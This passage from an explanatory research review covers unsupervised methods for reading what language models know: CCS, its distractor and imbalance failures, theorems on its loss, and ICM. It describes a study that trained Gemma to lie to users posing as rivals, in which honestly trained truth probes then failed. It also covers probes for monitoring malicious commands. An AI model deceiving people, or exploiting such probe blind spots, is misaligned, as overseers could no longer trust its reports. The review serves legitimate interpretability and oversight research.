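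Imbalance also makes truth less salient. If "Yes" is correct for a share s of the questions, the variance of the "Yes" texts along the truth direction is 4s(1 − s). This is 1 for a balanced dataset, but about 0.04 if "Yes" is correct for 99% of the questions. Even a distractor with a small variance could then easily be more salient than truth.

In tests on two of the original datasets, CCS performed worse as the data became more unbalanced. Its accuracy and AUROC both fell on IMDB film reviews, and the decline was somewhat smaller on RTE. On some datasets, however, CCS was surprisingly robust. Researchers can balance a dataset exactly only if they already know the answers, and many safety questions are heavily unbalanced by nature. For example, the answer to whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic should nearly always be "No".

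### A retest on Llama 3.1

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) repeated several of these tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 with more methods. Besides CCS and PCA, they tried prompting methods and easy-to-hard probes. An easy-to-hard probe trains on labelled examples of an easy task, here comparing the size of numbers, in the hope that it will also work on a harder one.

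One test used school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a distractor at random. When the distractor was a sycophancy cue, a mention in the prompt that a professor favoured one of the answers, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation in one of the solutions changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. So not every irrelevant feature greatly reduces accuracy, and the sycophancy cue probably had a larger effect because it was more salient.

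Another test used political statements that already differed in both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, the predictions of all the methods best matched the labels for leaning. When it asked about factual correctness, nearly all of the methods still followed leaning. This is more worrying than the results with "Banana" and "Shed", because leaning was not inserted as a distractor and will also be present in real political data. But the model had only 8 billion parameters and may not have encoded whether many of the statements were correct, which would leave leaning as the clearest signal.

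The results on imbalance only partly matched the predictions in the table above. CCS and PCA did significantly worse after training only on correct mathematical solutions, as expected, but after training only on incorrect ones they did as well as with balanced data, or better. In theory, normalisation should erase truth equally in both cases. The difference may be because Llama represented some of the incorrect solutions as correct. The data would then be more balanced in the model's representations, which normalisation acts on, than in the labels.

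Another task, closer to AI monitoring, was to distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The imbalance could not affect this probe because it was not trained on the commands. On the 8-billion-parameter version, its AUROC was only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

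Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics with political claims that have no factual answer, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give these claims intermediate scores. The researchers measured what share of the variance in scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50% means that the two kinds of question have the same distribution of scores. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. CCS mainly separated the two sources of questions. The researchers concede that this mixture is unrealistic, but the CCS loss rewards extreme probabilities, so one would expect overconfidence.

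### Attempted repairs

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractors before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, first averages the two activations in each contrast pair. One text is true and the other false, so truth should largely cancel out, while the effect of a word that appears in both texts remains. The method then groups pairs with similar averages into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. In a cluster where every text ends in "Banana", subtracting the average "Yes" activation also removes whatever is specific to "Yes" followed by "Banana". The table gives accuracy on film reviews in per cent, using Mistral-7B.

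| Distractor and method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words, PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion, CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion, PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The gains are large for random words, and for CCS when Alice states an opinion, but accuracy remains below the supervised probe's. The method made no real difference to the effects of prompt wording. Laurito and colleagues also say that the method cannot distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character the model simulates. If the character's belief reverses within a pair, it cancels out in the average, as truth does, so the clustering can't detect it. Smaller groups could also make the imbalance problem worse, since a cluster in which nearly every correct answer is "Yes" would lose its truth feature.

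Canavan and colleagues found that cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA on the mathematics problems with the professor's opinion. The professor named a different number in each problem, so the texts may have clustered less neatly than in the experiment with two repeated words.

The researchers also tested fixes that combined evidence. One added the CCS loss on the hard questions to an ordinary supervised loss on easy ones, so that the labels might steer the probe away from distractors. Others combined the scores of 128 or 256 directions, either random ones or the top principal components, weighted by agreement among the probes or by their accuracy on the easy, labelled task. These fixes sometimes helped. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that did not follow political leaning when the prompt asked about factual correctness. But no method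 worked reliably across all the tests, and without labels a user would have no direct way to notice that one had failed.

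## What the loss can identify, and what followed for eliciting latent knowledge

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the CCS loss does not favour truth over any other way of sorting the questions into two groups. The failures described so far could have come from weak models, unlucky prompts or too little data, but this result does not depend on any of these.

### Why any yes-or-no feature can reach zero loss

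Take any feature h that is either 1 or 0 for each question, such as whether a film review mentions a dog. Now build a probe that outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Substituting these outputs into the loss gives:

consistency term: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence term: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The confidence term is zero because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its prediction, ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))], equals h (Theorem 1).

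The table applies it to four film reviews with the added words "Banana" and "Shed". The text x⁺ contains the answer "positive" and x⁻ the answer "negative". Each cell gives p(x⁺) and p(x⁻).

| Review | Added word | Sentiment probe | Word probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Positive | Shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Negative | Banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Negative | Shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

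Both probes have zero loss on every review, but the word probe gets the sentiment right for only two of the four. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label four reviews, each with a probe that has zero loss, and every additional review doubles that number.

A real probe can only approach 0 and 1, because its outputs come from a sigmoid. Theorem 2 covers probes with any outputs. It starts from an existing probe and an arbitrary set of desired answers. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, both of its probabilities p become 1 − p. For the question about cats, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and the prediction changes from 0.85 to 0.15. The consistency term stays at 0.01, because the probabilities sum to 1.1 before the change and 0.9 after it, and both sums are 0.1 away from 1.

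The original confidence term does change, from 0.2² = 0.04 to 0.1² = 0.01, because it only rewards probabilities near 0. The proof therefore uses a symmetrised version, which squares the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). That number is 0.1 both before and after, so the total loss stays at 0.02. But the original loss has the same weakness, because swapping the two probabilities for any selection of questions also reverses those answers without changing the loss.

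Both theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. If the activations have more dimensions than there are training texts, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of the training set. But the labelling will carry over to new questions only if the model encodes something that corresponds to it. Whether CCS finds truth therefore depends on what the model encodes, how prominently it encodes it, and which solutions the training procedure tends to reach.

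This removes an argument for CCS without proving that CCS fails. Farquhar and colleagues say in their summary of the work that the method's defenders should bear the burden of proof, since nobody has shown why a linear probe should find knowledge rather than one of many other things. That seems fair. The zero-loss solutions of CCS need not agree on any question, whereas those of supervised training all agree on the labeled questions and can differ only on the unlabeled ones.

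### How a linear probe finds the added word

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, didn't see how the "Banana" result was possible, since a probe for the added word alone would have a high loss. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied in the comments on the summary that the probe detects the XOR (exclusive or) of the added word and the appended answer. This XOR is true when the text contains "Banana" or its answer is "negative", but not both. It is therefore true for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", which matches the word probe in the table.

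Marks objected that normalisation should have removed the information about the answer. It does remove that information, but not the XOR of the answer and the word. Let a be +1 if the answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative", and let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The XOR corresponds to the product a·w. Among the "positive" texts, a is always +1 and w is +1 half of the time, so the average of a·w is zero. The average is also zero among the "negative" texts, so subtracting each group's average removes a but leaves a·w unchanged.

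Truth in a contrast pair has the same form. If t is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, a text is true when a·t = +1. Shah pointed out that this makes the problem hard to fix with more normalisation, because a procedure that removed all such products would also remove truth. Cluster normalisation only partly avoids this, by removing particular products.

The design of CCS even selects for these products. Properties of the question alone, such as w and t, are the same in both halves of a pair, so subtracting one half from the other cancels them. Normalisation removes the answer word. This leaves combinations of the answer with something about the question, of which truth is only one.

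This assumes that the model encodes the XOR along its own direction. A linear probe cannot construct it from separate directions for the word and the answer, just as no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. Shah suggested that models might compute XORs because a network that has two features and their XOR can compute any logical function of the two with a linear operation. Marks found it very implausible that models would compute XORs of arbitrary features, and set out to prove Shah wrong.

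Marks tested Meta's LLaMA-2-13B on about 3,000 statements about city locations, half of them negated. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Marks then trained supervised probes on 80% of the data to detect the name, the negation, the truth of the statement, and the XORs of these features. On the remaining data, the probes detected the XORs perfectly or almost perfectly, including the XOR of name and negation, for which the model has no obvious use. That XOR could still be detected after Marks subtracted the averages of the negated and un-negated statements separately, as normalisation in CCS would.

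Marks conceded the point, but the tests show only that a probe can read XORs from the activations, not that the model uses them. The XOR of name and negation was also much less salient than either feature alone. A commenter who tried a similar test with Amazon reviews on another model reached only 75% on the XOR, which a probe can get without any encoding of the XOR by classifying three of the four combinations correctly. When Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights, the XOR probe did no better than this baseline, so the encoding probably comes from training rather than from the activations having many dimensions.

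The low salience in Marks's tests seems to conflict with the prominence of "Banana" in Chinchilla. Subtracting within pairs may explain part of the difference, since it removes the more salient features that would otherwise hide the XOR. Another explanation, which Varma offered Filan, is that Chinchilla had no instruction tuning, and an unexpected word can make such a model stop processing the review and continue with bananas.

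### Other people's beliefs

For ELK, Farquhar and colleagues worry more about the beliefs of other agents than about nonsense words, which are easy to remove from a dataset. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what political groups, believers in various superstitions and famous people think. If such a person believes a statement, they normally reject its negation, so their beliefs are as consistent as the model's own. Stricter consistency tests do not obviously help. One could require a probe that accepts both A and "A implies B" to accept B, but a simulated person's beliefs can satisfy this too.

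The simulated agent need not be human either. A capable system might consider what would follow if it were wrong about some important claim. It would then represent a second set of beliefs that matches its own except on that claim and whatever depends on it. No test of internal consistency could identify which set is its own. One commenter went further and argued that a model trained only to imitate text has no beliefs of its own to find, only simulations of human writers.

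Burns's plan was to list the few candidate features and check each one. He did not expect a model to consistently represent whether, say, Bill Gates would believe a statement unless the prompt mentioned Gates. Farquhar and colleagues doubt both steps. Models can store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, so they could represent the beliefs of a great many agents. Some of these beliefs, possibly including the model's own knowledge, may be detectable only with particular prompts. Even with a short list, it would be hard to tell which candidate is the model's knowledge if all of them agree with the available labels.

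They admit that they have conceptual reasons for this but no solid evidence. Roger found 20 perpendicular directions, but these don't settle the question because they mostly gave the same answers. Burns's restriction to features that a model represents *consistently* is also reasonable, because varying the prompt should eliminate beliefs that appear only when the prompt mentions whoever holds them. His proposed check is weaker. It assumes that human opinion will be unsure where no human knows the answer, but a simulated expert with superhuman knowledge could be confident and wrong.

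How much this matters depends on what we expect a solution to do. In the worst case, the reporter in the diamond example gives whatever answers pass the consistency checks, and Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that such checks might help but probably would not be enough. Farquhar and colleagues think a full solution is somewhere between "very very difficult" and "approximately impossible". They consider partial solutions hard but possible, and think supervised probes are a good place to start in many average cases. Varma expects reasonable progress from combining consistency checks with labels, as long as researchers collect better labels whenever a probe fails. Burns was explicitly not aiming at the worst case, so the disagreement is mainly about whether simulated beliefs would already cause problems in ordinary cases.

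Five of the paper's six authors stated their confidence in numbers. They were over 95% confident that CCS will not directly help to implement alignment strategies, and about 70% confident that the same is true of unsupervised methods based on consistency in general. The second figure leaves considerable room for a better method. They named three things that would change their minds substantially:

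- a demonstration, from the workings of a model, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge
- an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has found

Varma mentioned some possible leads for the first of these. A model may have to work out what is true before it can work out what someone else believes. If so, its own beliefs might appear in earlier layers or need fewer steps of computation. He knew of no structural property that researchers could already rely on.

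### Labels can be ambiguous too

Supervised probes avoid the "Banana" problem because correct labels rule out any feature that does not match them. But labels cannot separate two features that agree on every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change from trial to trial, so the letter alone does not reveal the answer.

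If a researcher trains a probe for the secret bit only on conversations with allies, the labels fit both the true bit and the answer that the task prescribes, because the two are always the same there. In conversations with rivals the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of r for the true bit must have an AUROC of 1 − r for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Google's Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, and a probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth. A researcher who saw only the first result could wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

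Testing the probe on more conversations with allies would not have exposed the problem. With one prompt for Llama 3.1, two probes were perfect on new conversations with allies but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 with rivals. But the ambiguity does not always make a probe fail. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and probes trained on conversations with allies still reached AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 with rivals.

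The mixed probe's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The secret bit is in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the input rather than anything like a belief. Pushing Gemma's activations along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The mixed probe also had about twice as much training data.

Still, the experiment shows an advantage of labels. Once a researcher suspects that two features have been confused, labeled examples on which they disagree can separate them. CCS can't do this because its loss is the same for both features. But labeling such examples requires someone to know the truth in conversations where the model lies, and Jayabahu notes that these examples may not exist for a model that nobody has caught lying. For questions beyond human knowledge, nobody could supply the labels.

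### Internal coherence maximization

The most prominent successor to CCS searches for labels instead of a direction in the activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), with Burns among the co-authors. ICM looks for a set of labels that the model itself finds coherent, then fine-tunes the model on them. It gives each candidate set the score

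U = α · P − I

P measures mutual predictability by adding up the log probabilities the model gives to each example's label when it is shown the other examples with their labels. The term I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same mathematics problem that are both labelled true. α sets the balance between P and I. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search could give every example the same label, since such labels are very predictable.

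There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and proceeds one example at a time. It gives the example the label the model rates most probable given the current labels, then repairs any contradictions. It keeps the result if the score goes up. To avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, though fewer as the search goes on. Because the labels are ordinary words such as "True" and "False", the model's understanding of those words can determine which group is which, so ICM does not need the extra bit that CCS took from the test labels.

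The table gives Llama 3.1's accuracy in per cent. The last column shows its accuracy after fine-tuning on correct labels for the first two tasks, and on ordinary crowd workers' labels for the third.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Human-provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67 | 77 | 78 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63 | 91 | 92 |
| More helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 53 | 68 | 66 |

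ICM also reached 80% accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human annotators. In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A stronger reward model rated this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with production-quality human labels. The ICM-trained assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. These results are much stronger than any from CCS, although ICM retrains the model while CCS only fits a linear probe to it.

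Part of the success has simpler explanations. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues closed 53 to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labelled examples just by putting a few examples with *random* labels into the prompt. A method that reused the model's own predictions as examples and removed contradictions closed 83 to 100% without calculating mutual predictability, though reusing predictions may still indirectly favour mutually predictable labels. As with CCS and PCA, a much simpler method did nearly as well as the one with the more elaborate justification.

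They also found that the TruthfulQA result benefits from leaked label information. The consistency check forces two answers to the same question to share a label whenever their correct labels match, so one obviously false answer can reveal that others are false. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. When they increased the training sets from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, accuracy with correct labels rose by about 10 points, while their unsupervised methods gained less or nothing. They did not test ICM itself at that size.

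Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer to the objection that many features satisfy logical consistency, but it is only a partial answer. A model that had read a hundred reviews labelled by whether they ended in "Banana" could easily predict the next label, so that labelling would also be mutually predictable. The words "True" and "False" and the description of the task should make this labelling less likely, but the score does not rule it out. The score also does not distinguish what the model knows from a coherent set of human misconceptions.

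Wen and colleagues state that ICM works only for concepts that are salient to the model. To show this, they invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked for the better poem without revealing the preference. ICM did no better than chance. Anthropic, where most of the research took place, also lists long inputs as a limitation because the prompt must hold many examples. The Claude experiment, however, used a variant designed for longer texts.

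The sun poems show what happens when the desired concept is not salient, but a salient wrong concept is a greater danger for ELK. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their simple techniques may fail where people hold false beliefs that are consistent and salient. Canavan and colleagues tested one of these techniques with distractors as a substitute for ICM that requires less computation, and it was not reliable there either. Wen and colleagues themselves would keep people involved to write the principles a model should follow and to check that it interprets them as intended.
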